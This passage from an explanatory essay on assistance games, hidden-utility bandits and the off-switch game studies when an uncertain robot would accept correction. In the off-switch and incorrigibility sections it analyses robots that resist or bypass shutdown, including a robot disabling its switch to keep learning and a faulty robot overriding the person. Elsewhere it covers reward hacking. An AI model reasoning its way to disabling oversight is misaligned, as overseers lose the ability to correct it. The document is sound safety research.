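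This student would have made the same mistake alone, but the robot can also make things worse. Without the robot, a student who occasionally tried something different would eventually return to the new conference and discover that it was good. The robot would treat the student's suggestion to return as a slip and recommend the familiar conference anyway.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

Some people who learn badly on their own are very easy to help. Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1, and a person follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule: after a 1 they suggest the same arm again, and after a 0 they suggest a different one at random. If there are two arms, which give a 1 80% and 50% of the time, a person following this rule alone spends about 71% of their turns on the better one. They earn about 0.09 less per turn than they would by always choosing the better arm, and they never improve.

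With a robot pulling the arms, the same person can do as well as the best possible learner. If the robot pulled the second arm and the person suggests it again, the reward must have been 1, and if they suggest any other arm, it must have been 0. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward and use the best bandit algorithm instead of following the person's suggestions. This would work equally well if the person suggested the first arm after every 0 and the second after every 1, even though those suggestions would have nothing to do with which arm was better.

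A more sensible learner may reveal less about their rewards. Someone who has pulled an arm 40 times will probably suggest it again whatever the next reward is, so the robot can't infer that reward from the suggestion.

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any robot can do. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. If there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must contain at least

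$$(1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a 10% chance of error, this comes to 0.8 bits. The bound is loose, because the proof rounds one term up to a whole bit. Without the rounding, the requirement is about 1.4 of the 2 bits needed to identify one arm out of four. With two arms, the published bound is never above zero, so it requires nothing.

The suggestions can't contain information the person doesn't have. However clearly the person communicates, the robot has to pull each arm often enough for the person to learn its value.

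### What happened in the simulations

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in a bandit with four arms and 50 turns. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and otherwise 0. Programs played the part of people, each following one of five learning strategies. The ε-greedy program usually chose the arm with the best record, but picked at random 10% of the time. Two others used win-stay-lose-shift and Thompson sampling. The fourth used a noisy form of optimism that psychologists have used to model human choices. The fifth used the Gittins index, the ideal rule for a bandit with discounting and no time limit.

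Each robot was a neural network. The researchers trained a separate one for each strategy a person might use, and another to help a noisily optimal person, who knew the best arm but made random mistakes. The table shows how much total reward each robot added compared with no help.

| The person's actual strategy | Robot trained for that strategy | Robot trained for an ε-greedy learner | Robot trained for a noisily optimal person |
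|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Noisy optimism | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of about 7.3 without help and 3.5 with the right robot. That is close to the 3.2 of the Gittins index, the best strategy without help. For four of the five strategies, a robot that assumed the person was noisily optimal was worse than no robot.

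The loss in the last row of the first column must come from imperfect training, since a robot that copied every suggestion would lose nothing. The robot trained for ε-greedy learners helped all the strategies except the Gittins index, so a rough model of learning can sometimes be enough to help. But a rough model can also be worse than ignoring learning. A robot trained for Gittins-index learners reduced the reward of a Thompson sampler by 1.53, while the robot that ignored learning reduced it by 0.19.

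In a separate test, the researchers inferred the arms' payoff probabilities from a learner's first five choices. For three of the five strategies, they got worse estimates by wrongly assuming that the learner was noisily optimal than by using no data.

They also measured how much information the first five suggestions contained about the best arm for 12 strategies, including variants of the ones above. Regret after assistance tended to be lower when the suggestions contained more information (correlation −0.82). A person with a more predictable strategy was generally easier to help, because random choices obscure what the person has learned.

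Another version of the problem is closer to a hidden-utility bandit. On each turn, the robot first decides whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose one, so it can learn from the person only by giving up a turn. The trained robot typically began by trying all the arms so that the person could learn about them. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally used the arm the person seemed to prefer. When its designers assumed the person was noisily optimal, it skipped the first stage. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies a similar trade-off between giving the advice that works best with what a person knows now and giving them chances to learn. The better choice depends on how heavily the algorithm discounts later results and how well the person learns.

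There is some evidence from real people that the program that learns best alone isn't always the one that helps people most. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 turns at a time. The roles were reversed, with a program suggesting a machine and the person choosing which to play. Two of the programs had almost equal regret when they played alone, 22 and 23, but people working with the first did better by 6 points on average. A third program had a regret of 36 alone, yet people did about as well with it as with the program that scored 23. People switched to a suggestion on the spot only about 4% of the time, but the suggestions affected their later choices.

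This study doesn't test whether a robot can infer what a real person has learned. Chan reviewed the 2019 work about seven years later in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan sees its main result as showing that ignoring a person's learning can lead to permanent mistakes, but thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting and that a test with real human data would have made the work much stronger.

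### What can an observer learn by watching?

An observer who can't intervene may still learn from the timing of a learner's choices how much better one arm is than another. A good learner quickly abandons a terrible arm but keeps returning to one that is almost as good as the best. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) use this pattern to estimate the arms' values, assuming that the observer knows which algorithm the learner uses and how good the best arm is.

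They also prove that in the worst case the error for an arm is at least 1/(16√n), where n is the average number of times the learner pulls it. A very efficient learner pulls a bad arm only about log T times in T turns. Watching for a million turns instead of a thousand therefore doubles n and lowers this bound by only about 30%.

Knowing that a learner eventually does well isn't enough for an observer to work out the rewards from the learner's choices. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who picks arms at random for a fixed period and then always uses the one with the highest average. The observer learns nothing about the rewards from the random choices, and learns only which arm seemed best from the final one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for any learner whose average regret goes to zero.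 If a learner always picks the first arm, the observer can't tell whether the other arms are worthless or exactly as good. The observer can still do almost as well as the learner by copying the learner's previous choice.

The observer can learn more if the person never stops making Boltzmann-rational mistakes, because the frequency of those mistakes depends on the gap in value between the options. The same is true of the teachers in a hidden-utility bandit. Suppose a person with β = 1 ends up choosing ICLR twice as often as ICML. The gap in value is then ln 2, or about 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind improve over time, as long as the person's own estimates do too.

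A learner's choices also reflect their beliefs, which may be false. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover the gaps the learner believes in at each moment. Their method works only while the learner is still exploring, because once someone almost always picks the same arm, very different beliefs lead to the same behaviour. It also needs to know how likely the learner is to choose each arm. In one set of simulations, the researchers estimated this from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, during which the learner didn't update its beliefs. A person would usually learn something over that many choices.

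### Biases that experience doesn't remove

Inexperience goes away with practice, but people may also have lasting biases. A robot with an accurate model of these biases can use them to learn what people want. Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that some irrational behaviour reveals more about what a person wants than rational behaviour does. For example, a short-sighted person's choices may depend on the rewards in a situation where a rational person would make the same choice regardless.

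*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a person who exaggerates losses and small probabilities. The robot saw a label for each reward but not its value, much as the agent in the fruit example sees an apple but not what it is worth. It knew the exact form of the person's bias, so it looked for values that would explain the person's choices given that bias, then used them to choose an arm.

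When the riskier arm was better, the robot raised the person's average total from 81.98 to 84.12, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.058). An unbiased learner earned 100.44. When the safer arm was better, the robot lowered the person's total from 161.41 to 159.18, because the bias had already been steering the person towards the safer arm.

Both studies looked at what a robot can do when it knows the bias. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a robot cannot discover one simple kind of bias by watching what someone does.

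In their model, each arm succeeds or fails, and the user learns by Thompson sampling. A biased user sometimes misperceives the result. They perceive a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an arm really succeeds with probability μ, the user perceives a success with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

In one of the researchers' examples, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, so ν = 0.15 + 0.6μ.

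| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Success rate the biased user perceives | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Now suppose an unbiased user lives in a different world, where the arms actually succeed at the rates in the second row. If both users start with the same beliefs, they have the same chance of picking any given arm on the first turn. Whichever arm they pick, they have the same chance of recording a success, so they have the same chance of holding any given belief on the second turn. The same reasoning applies to every later turn. Their choices therefore have exactly the same probabilities, and an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart better than chance, no matter how many choices there are.

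This is similar to the ambiguity of scale in a hidden-utility bandit, and in this example it does little harm. The bias shrinks every gap to 60% of its real size but keeps the arms in the same order, so the biased user still learns to prefer the third arm. A robot that only has to choose an arm doesn't need to know about the bias. The bias would matter if the robot had to weigh the third arm's advantage over the second against a fee, because the advantage would appear to be 0.06 instead of 0.10.

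A bias that reverses the order of the arms is more serious. Biechy and colleagues also test u = 0.30 and v = 0.80. With the four arms above, this would give perceived success rates of 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.625. The user would settle on the first arm, which is actually the worst, and would look exactly like someone whose best arm it was.

The theorem assumes that a result can be good or bad regardless of how the user experiences it. This makes sense for a medicine, which may fail to work even if the patient feels better. It makes less sense for food, because if someone enjoys every meal at a restaurant, it isn't clear in what sense the meals could be failures.

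### The confirmation trap

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias. The user perceives every success correctly, but the more confident they are in an arm, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. Each false success then makes them more confident in that arm.

Suppose a user starts out 2/3 confident that an arm will succeed, and notices a failure with probability (1 − confidence)². At first they notice one failure in nine. After ten perceived successes in a row, their confidence is 12/13 and they notice only one failure in 169. Even if the arm fails half the time, a user who keeps choosing it has less than a 20% chance of ever noticing a failure.

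The researchers prove that, under mild conditions on the user's starting beliefs, such a user has a positive probability of choosing an inferior arm forever, which they call a confirmation trap. Regret then grows linearly with the number of turns, whereas it grows only logarithmically for an unbiased Thompson sampler.

In one simulation, four arms succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The biased users started with a confidence of 2/3 in the first arm and 1/4 in each of the others. They got trapped on the first arm in 46% of runs, and after 1,000 turns their average regret was 17 times that of unbiased users with the same starting beliefs. These figures depend heavily on the starting beliefs, which strongly favoured the wrong arm, so they don't show how often real people get trapped.

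A robot that explores on the user's behalf, as in the assistive bandit, might not solve the problem. Once the user had tried an arm often enough to become confident in it, they would start to overlook its failures too, and could end up believing that every arm almost always succeeds.

### Testing a user by making things fail

Biechy and colleagues propose detecting confirmation bias by making an arm fail on purpose. An unbiased user notices the failures and leaves the arm, while a biased user mistakes many of them for successes and stays.

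In the main test, users begin with a confidence of 5/6 in the arm, then are forced to choose it 16 times in a row while it fails every time. An unbiased user's confidence falls to about 0.23, below their confidence in the alternatives. A biased user who perceives every failure as a success becomes more confident, reaching about 0.95. Checking whether the user then chooses the arm again identifies the bias with about 95% accuracy. A gentler version makes the arm fail only when the user chooses it freely. It takes 27 turns to reach the same accuracy, but an unbiased user experiences fewer than ten forced failures on average, because they soon stop choosing the arm.

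This test used extremely biased users, who at first would notice only about one failure in 3,600. It still worked for users who noticed one in twelve, taking 18 turns in the forced version and 34 in the gentler one. For users who noticed one in nine, the forced version took 24 turns, but the gentler version didn't reach the target within 600. If the bias is weak enough, biased users lose confidence after repeated failures and behave much like unbiased ones.

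Forced failures can also be useless against the first kind of bias, which doesn't depend on beliefs. If v is 0, the biased user sometimes misses a success but always recognises a failure. A forced failure therefore looks the same to the biased user as to the unbiased user in the matching world, and their choices remain identical. Forced successes would distinguish them, because the biased user would miss some. If v is above 0, forced failures provide some evidence. With v = 0.15, the biased user would mistake about three in 20 forced failures for successes, while the unbiased user would mistake none. Biechy and colleagues don't work out how many turns it would take to tell the users apart.

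Their proofs that watching fails and that intervening works therefore apply to different biases. They leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching, in which case forced failures might be unnecessary.

They also tried the test with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. When it saw only the users' choices, it was right about whether a user was biased 49% to 51% of the time. When it also saw a record of forced failures, its confidence scores ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92% of the time, but its yes-or-no answers were right at most about 68% of the time. In another experiment, the model played the user and, after reading a history that made it confident of success, reported up to 35% of failures as successes.

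Forcing failures on real people would be hard to justify. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and damage their trust, and that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited". They recommend testing only people who have consented, when little is at stake, and using real evidence that the person can check.

The harm would also fall mainly on unbiased users, who respond sensibly to the false evidence and abandon an arm that may be the best one. Biased users hardly notice the failures. If one user in 20 is biased and the test correctly classifies 95% of each group, half of the users it identifies as biased are unbiased.

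The test also assumes users take every failure at face value. Someone who has eaten well at a restaurant for years and then has 16 bad meals in a row might reasonably suspect something unusual is going on. If they went back once more to find out, the test would classify them as biased.

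## What does the model show about alignment under uncertainty?

The teacher in a hidden-utility bandit only answers questions. People who want a machine to understand them can also demonstrate what they want, object, or switch the machine off. The assistance game allows for all of this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game in which a person and a robot both act and earn the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants and which only the person knows. The robot aims to maximise the person's reward, not copy their desires, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee rather than want coffee itself.

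Both players gain when the robot learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach it. In one example, a person chooses to make two staples, two paperclips or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then chooses to make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. When both players choose as well as possible, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

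"Hidden-Utility Bandits" also simulates a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which places are valuable. The robot did better after informative routes, which visited several good places, than after routes that went straight to the best one. It did best when it expected the person to be moderately noisy. As with teachers in the bandit, a person who never errs would behave the same way under many different utilities.

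### What fixing the teachers gains and loses

Freedman and colleagues argue that fixing how the teachers behave makes the bandit much more tractable than a full assistance game, because the bandit is then an ordinary POMDP. An assistance game is a decentralised POMDP, in which players with different private information have to plan together, and general algorithms for such problems take time that grows doubly exponentially.

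This comparison overstates the gain, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that their game reduces to a POMDP with one decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who doesn't know θ and instructs both players. The hidden states are the combinations of world state and θ, but each instruction to the person must specify an action for every possible θ. If a professor chooses between two answers and each of the three paper types has ten possible utilities, there are 1,000 possible utility functions and therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible instructions for a single question. In the bandit, the professor follows the Boltzmann formula and the system has six actions.

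According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), later methods of planning for the full game improve exponentially on the original reduction but are still too slow to use while a robot is acting. The paper's own method solves the game exactly for a class of problems in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

Fixing how the teachers answer also makes them less useful. In the oracle example, Professor 3's honest answers can't show whether application papers are worth 8 or 6. If the professor could choose answers strategically, the professor and the system could agree in advance that "application" means 8 and "benchmark" means 6. One answer would then reveal the value, as the oracle does, and raise the expected total from 580 to 584.1.

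Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it is infeasible to program a real person to follow such a plan. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms that let a person and an assistant each learn their part over T rounds. The pair's regret, measured against about 63% of the optimal reward, grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they start with a shared code that links the person's actions to the assistant's policies, it grows roughly as √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret would be 1,000 with the shared code and about 32,000 without it.

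The bandit's teachers can't interrupt, and they also can't refuse a question. For example, a professor who thinks both papers would mislead the student can only say which is better.

Researchers have begun to solve much larger assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a Minecraft-like environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas the few earlier studies had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters.

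### Learning while acting

In two-phase reward learning, a system first collects answers and then acts on what it has learned, whereas an assistant can do both at once. Freedman and colleagues cite *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 workshop paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, for the observation that optimal assistants develop useful habits such as asking questions only when necessary.

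A small bandit shows how this habit arises. Suppose a familiar conference offers only benchmark papers, worth 5. A new conference has a 90% chance of also offering only benchmark papers and a 10% chance of offering only application papers. Application papers are equally likely to be worth 8 or 2, and learning which from an oracle takes a day. With γ = 0.99, the strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Chance of asking | Expected discounted total |
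|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 500 |
| Ask first, then recommend | 100% | 509.9 |
| Try the new conference, and ask only if it offers application papers | 10% | 514.2 |

The best strategy usually doesn't ask the question, because the agent can find out whether the answer would matter by making one recommendation. A system that has to finish asking before it acts can't find this out first.

*AssistanceZero* applies a similar argument to chatbots, claiming that ordinary RLHF discourages them from asking clarifying questions. This is plausible, since an annotator comparing two replies to the same prompt may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better answer later.

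The bandit simulations are weaker evidence for interleaving than this arithmetic, because the active agent had other advantages over the two-phase agents.

### Would an uncertain robot let a person switch it off?

A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. Their robot is considering an action whose utility to a person, U, it doesn't know. It has three options:

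1. It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

If the person knows U and never errs, waiting is always at least as good as the other options, because the person allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could do either.

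People do make mistakes, so suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). Waiting yields +10 if the action is good and the person allows it, and −10 if it is bad and the person allows it by mistake:

$$10\,p(1-\varepsilon) - 10\,(1-p)\,\varepsilon = 10\,(p-\varepsilon)$$

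The difference is 10(1 − p − ε), so waiting beats acting exactly when ε < 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it went ahead. Waiting also beats switching off when ε < p. The table uses ε = 0.05.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the person | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −9.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 30% | −4.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
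| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0 |

The rule depends on the stakes being equal. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, a robot that was 99% confident would expect 8.9 from acting and about 9.4 from waiting. So a small chance of disaster can make even a confident robot defer, as long as its belief includes the disaster.

For a belief in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

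$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car knows roughly what it should do and the child's decision would be poor evidence of whether the car was driving well.

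*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants waits when it should act and chooses badly among the actions it could propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the same incentive to wait reduced the robot's usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

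### Asking for an answer and accepting it

The off-switch game can almost be written as a hidden-utility bandit. One arm produces the result of the robot's proposed action, another produces nothing, and the person compares the two. But an agent in a bandit can ask and then ignore the answer, while a robot that waits in the off-switch game has to accept the person's decision. If the bandit agent is 99% sure that the action is good and a person who errs 5% of the time says to stop, its confidence falls only to 84% and it goes ahead.

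This is why errors affect asking and handing over control differently. If asking takes no time or money, an answer can't make an ideal agent worse off on average, because the agent can disregard it. Handing over control can make the agent worse off, as in the last row of the table.

Freedman and colleagues simulated an agent that could ask questions but had no off switch, so their simulations don't test whether it would accept correction. The idea that such an agent would do so comes from the off-switch game, a mathematical result about a single decision.

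### What happens as the robot grows confident?

The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it learns more about U. If its belief about U is a bell curve with mean 5 and the person never errs, deferring adds about 2.0 when the standard deviation is 10, 0.42 when it is 5, and 0.02 when it is 2.5.

Suppose a robot faces the same decision every day about an action worth either +10 or −10. It starts out 50% confident that the action is good, and the person who approves or blocks it errs 5% of the time. One approval raises the robot's confidence to 95%, which makes waiting for approval and acting without it equally good. A second approval raises it to 99.7%, and the robot stops waiting. This is reasonable on average, because if it kept waiting, the person would mistakenly block a good action about one day in 20. But in about one in 360 such cases, both approvals were mistakes, and the robot now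 does harm every day.

A robot that can still see the person reach for the disabled switch could recover, since two attempts would cancel the two approvals. In a hidden-utility bandit, a teacher can object only when the agent asks, so an agent that has stopped asking won't learn that the teacher objects.

Seeing the objection doesn't help if the robot misinterprets it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that makes the robot calculate the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it calculates the value as either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the game has an expected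 value of about −1.

Adding an off switch on the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can.

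Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a working robot shuts down instead of doing anything useful. If the reward equals what the robot expects from continuing past the switch, the outcome depends on whether going around the switch is slightly worse or slightly better for the robot. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate piece of code that programmers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is faulty. The robot must also have no reason to remove it.

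Freedman and colleagues' naive algorithm shows that sign errors are a realistic worry. Its faulty rescaling formula can reverse the ranking of the items, and when it does, more answers from the teachers only make the algorithm more certain of the wrong order.

### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even before the robot is confident. *Updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an uncertain robot has a better option than letting people switch it off. It can stay on, learn what it needs by watching them, and then pursue the goal itself. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

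In the ±10 example, suppose the robot can disable the switch and study the person until it knows whether the action is good. If studying reduces the payoff by c, this plan is worth 10p − c, while waiting is worth 10(p − ε). When ε is 0.05, the robot should disable the switch if c is less than 0.5. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the only evidence, and they acknowledge that other sources of information could give the robot a reason to disable the switch.

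If the robot's conclusions are right, the person benefits, because the robot does what they want without the mistakes they make 5% of the time. The danger is that it learns everything it can and is still wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips but doesn't know which colour they prefer. It asks about the colour, gets an honest answer, and makes paperclips of that colour despite everyone's objections.

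Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot uncertain about things it can't learn by watching people. But then it would also learn nothing from a person reaching for the switch, so it would have no reason to defer and would act on its average estimate of utility.

In a short debate with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in the same article, Stuart Russell replies that the paperclip machine is certain of something false, which can happen only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero. He argues that a machine with a broad starting belief would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Disabling the switch to "keep observing" might itself do harm, so the machine should ask about that too. Russell adds that if the machine ended up with a utility function only 0.1% different from the right one, people would probably still be much better off than on their own.

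Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can be long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to end far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that could safely run things by itself, but people still couldn't switch it off.

The conference example supports Yudkowsky's point about when learning stops. If the system assigns a 75% chance to application papers being worth 8 and a 25% chance to their being worth 6, it shouldn't spend a day consulting an oracle, even a perfect one. It recommends ICLR forever, despite the 25% chance that this is the wrong choice. By its own estimate the risk is small, because being wrong would lose only 0.2 a day.

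But suppose application papers are worth 0, which the system considers impossible. ICLR is then worth 0.2 a day and ICML 4.0, so the system loses 3.8 a day, 19 times what it thought it was risking. A single answer from Professor 3 in favour of benchmark papers would prevent this, because the system would then conclude that application papers are worth 6 and recommend ICML. The system never asks, because it is sure that Professor 3 would prefer application papers.

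Russell's point about small errors also holds in the bandit if the error is small for every item. If each estimated utility is within 0.1 of the truth and the system knows the mixes, the arm it picks yields at most 0.2 less utility per pull, on average, than the best arm. This limit doesn't apply to a system that is right about benchmark and theory papers but badly wrong about application papers. The disagreement therefore depends on whether designers can give a machine a starting belief broad enough to include the truth. The bandit doesn't test this, because Freedman and colleagues included the true utilities in the agent's list.

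Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone knows how to give a deep learning system an uncertain goal of this kind. Russell replies that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Freedman and colleagues' agent is entirely programmable, with an explicit belief and a search procedure, so its success doesn't show that a language model could learn to do the same.

### Acting on uncertain rewards without asking

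In the bandit model, an agent that can't ask any more questions should choose the arm with the highest average estimated value, however uncertain that estimate is. Suppose one arm is known to be worth 5 and another is equally likely to be worth 12 or 0. Without a useful teacher, the agent pulls the second arm because its average is 6. A designer who doubts the agent's estimates might prefer it to choose the first.

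Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, takes this more cautious approach. Reward hacking means finding actions that score well on an imperfect reward but don't achieve what people want. Singha's method trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, and measures how much annotators disagree about it. The more the networks or the annotators disagree, the less weight the agent gives to the reward.

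In tests on grid worlds and simulated walking robots, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. Safety violations stayed near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations. However, the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with greater uncertainty. Carey's faulty robot would break this assumption if all its networks contained the same sign error, because the networks would agree with each other.

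Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, also study when a system can learn an unknown reward at all. Their learner leaves a language model unchanged and picks the best of several answers the model produces. Every answer is either good or bad. The learner trains on sets of answers in which someone has marked all the good ones, and then has to pick a good answer to a new prompt. If the model gives a good answer at least 10% of the time, 30 attempts are enough for a 95% chance that one of them is good.

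The learner must also be able to recognise the good answer, which depends on how varied the possible reward functions are. If one answer in each of d pairs is labelled good and the other bad, there are 2^d possible labellings. The "alignment dimension" is the largest d for which some set of d pairs has, for each labelling, a possible reward function that matches it. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if this dimension is finite. A list of 1,000 possible reward functions has a dimension of at most 9, since ten pairs would need 1,024 different functions. If the dimension is infinite, the learner can see labels for any number of pairs and still be unable to tell which answer in the next pair is good.

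The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of the possibilities. A designer can make learning easier by considering fewer reward functions, but this makes it more likely that the true one is missing.

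## What if the teachers are misjudged or want different things?

The agent in a hidden-utility bandit assumes that it knows how reliable each teacher is and that all the teachers share one utility function. If it is wrong about their reliability, it misreads good evidence. If they don't share a utility function, there may be no single set of utilities to find.

### Misjudging one teacher

If the conference system misjudges every professor's β by the same factor, all the gaps it infers change in proportion and it still ranks the conferences correctly. Misjudging a single professor can do more harm. Suppose one professor compares application papers with benchmark papers, and another compares benchmark papers with theory papers. Both have a β of 0.5, but the system assumes the first has a β of 1.5. This professor prefers application papers 82% of the time, which gives log odds of 1.5. The system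 divides by 1.5 instead of 0.5, so it infers a gap of 1 instead of 3. It correctly infers that the other gap is 4, and so calculates ICLR's lead as 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2. It recommends ICML forever and loses 100 in discounted utility, and further answers only make it more confident. The system picks the wrong conference if it overestimates the first professor's β, or underestimates the second's, by a factor of more than 2.25.

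The system could catch this mistake by asking about the third pair. If it has the right β for a professor who compares application papers with theory papers, the answers will imply a gap of 7, but the other two gaps add up to only 5. More generally, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that one set of utilities can fit the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of pairs.

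Choices can pass the test even when the utilities learned from them are wrong. If people lean towards answers in a familiar format, their choices can pass perfectly, and the learner will count familiarity as part of the utility. It will then rank a worse answer above a better one whenever the worse one's extra familiarity outweighs the difference in quality.

### How much harm does a wrong model do?

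Freedman and colleagues cite several earlier papers for the claim that reward learning is highly sensitive to wrong assumptions about feedback. One of those papers, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), is more reassuring than that claim, because it proves an optimistic result as well as a pessimistic one.

Hong and colleagues' pessimistic result is that a model can be almost exactly right about how people behave and still lead to a badly wrong reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown θ determines which numbers they like. The person behaves as the learner expects, except that when θ is below 0.001 they become a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval around one particular number. If the interval is small enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the learner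 sees the person pick that number, it misses overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person has to depart from the learner's model at exactly the points the learner observes.

The optimistic result assumes that people's choices respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, an action that has become less popular as a reward rises can't become more popular again as it rises further. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

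$$\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply the evidence singles out one reward. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound.

For a Boltzmann-rational teacher, c is the smallest value of the Fisher information, β²p(1 − p), over all the gaps the agent considers possible. Suppose the gap is 3, a professor's β is 0.5, the agent assumes it is 0.6, and gaps can be as large as 7. The bound on the error in the inferred gap is then about 1.5, while the actual error is 0.5. For Professor 3, whose β is 50, c is practically zero, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

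Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They trained a program to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's moves. The more closely the assumed model matched the program, the better the estimate. There was no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the estimate. The learner had only one unknown number to find, so this was a fairly easy test.

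Small errors about the teachers may do little harm, but the usual assumptions may be larger errors. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, a robot that wrongly assumed a biased person was Boltzmann-rational did far worse than one that knew about the bias.

### Options the person never had

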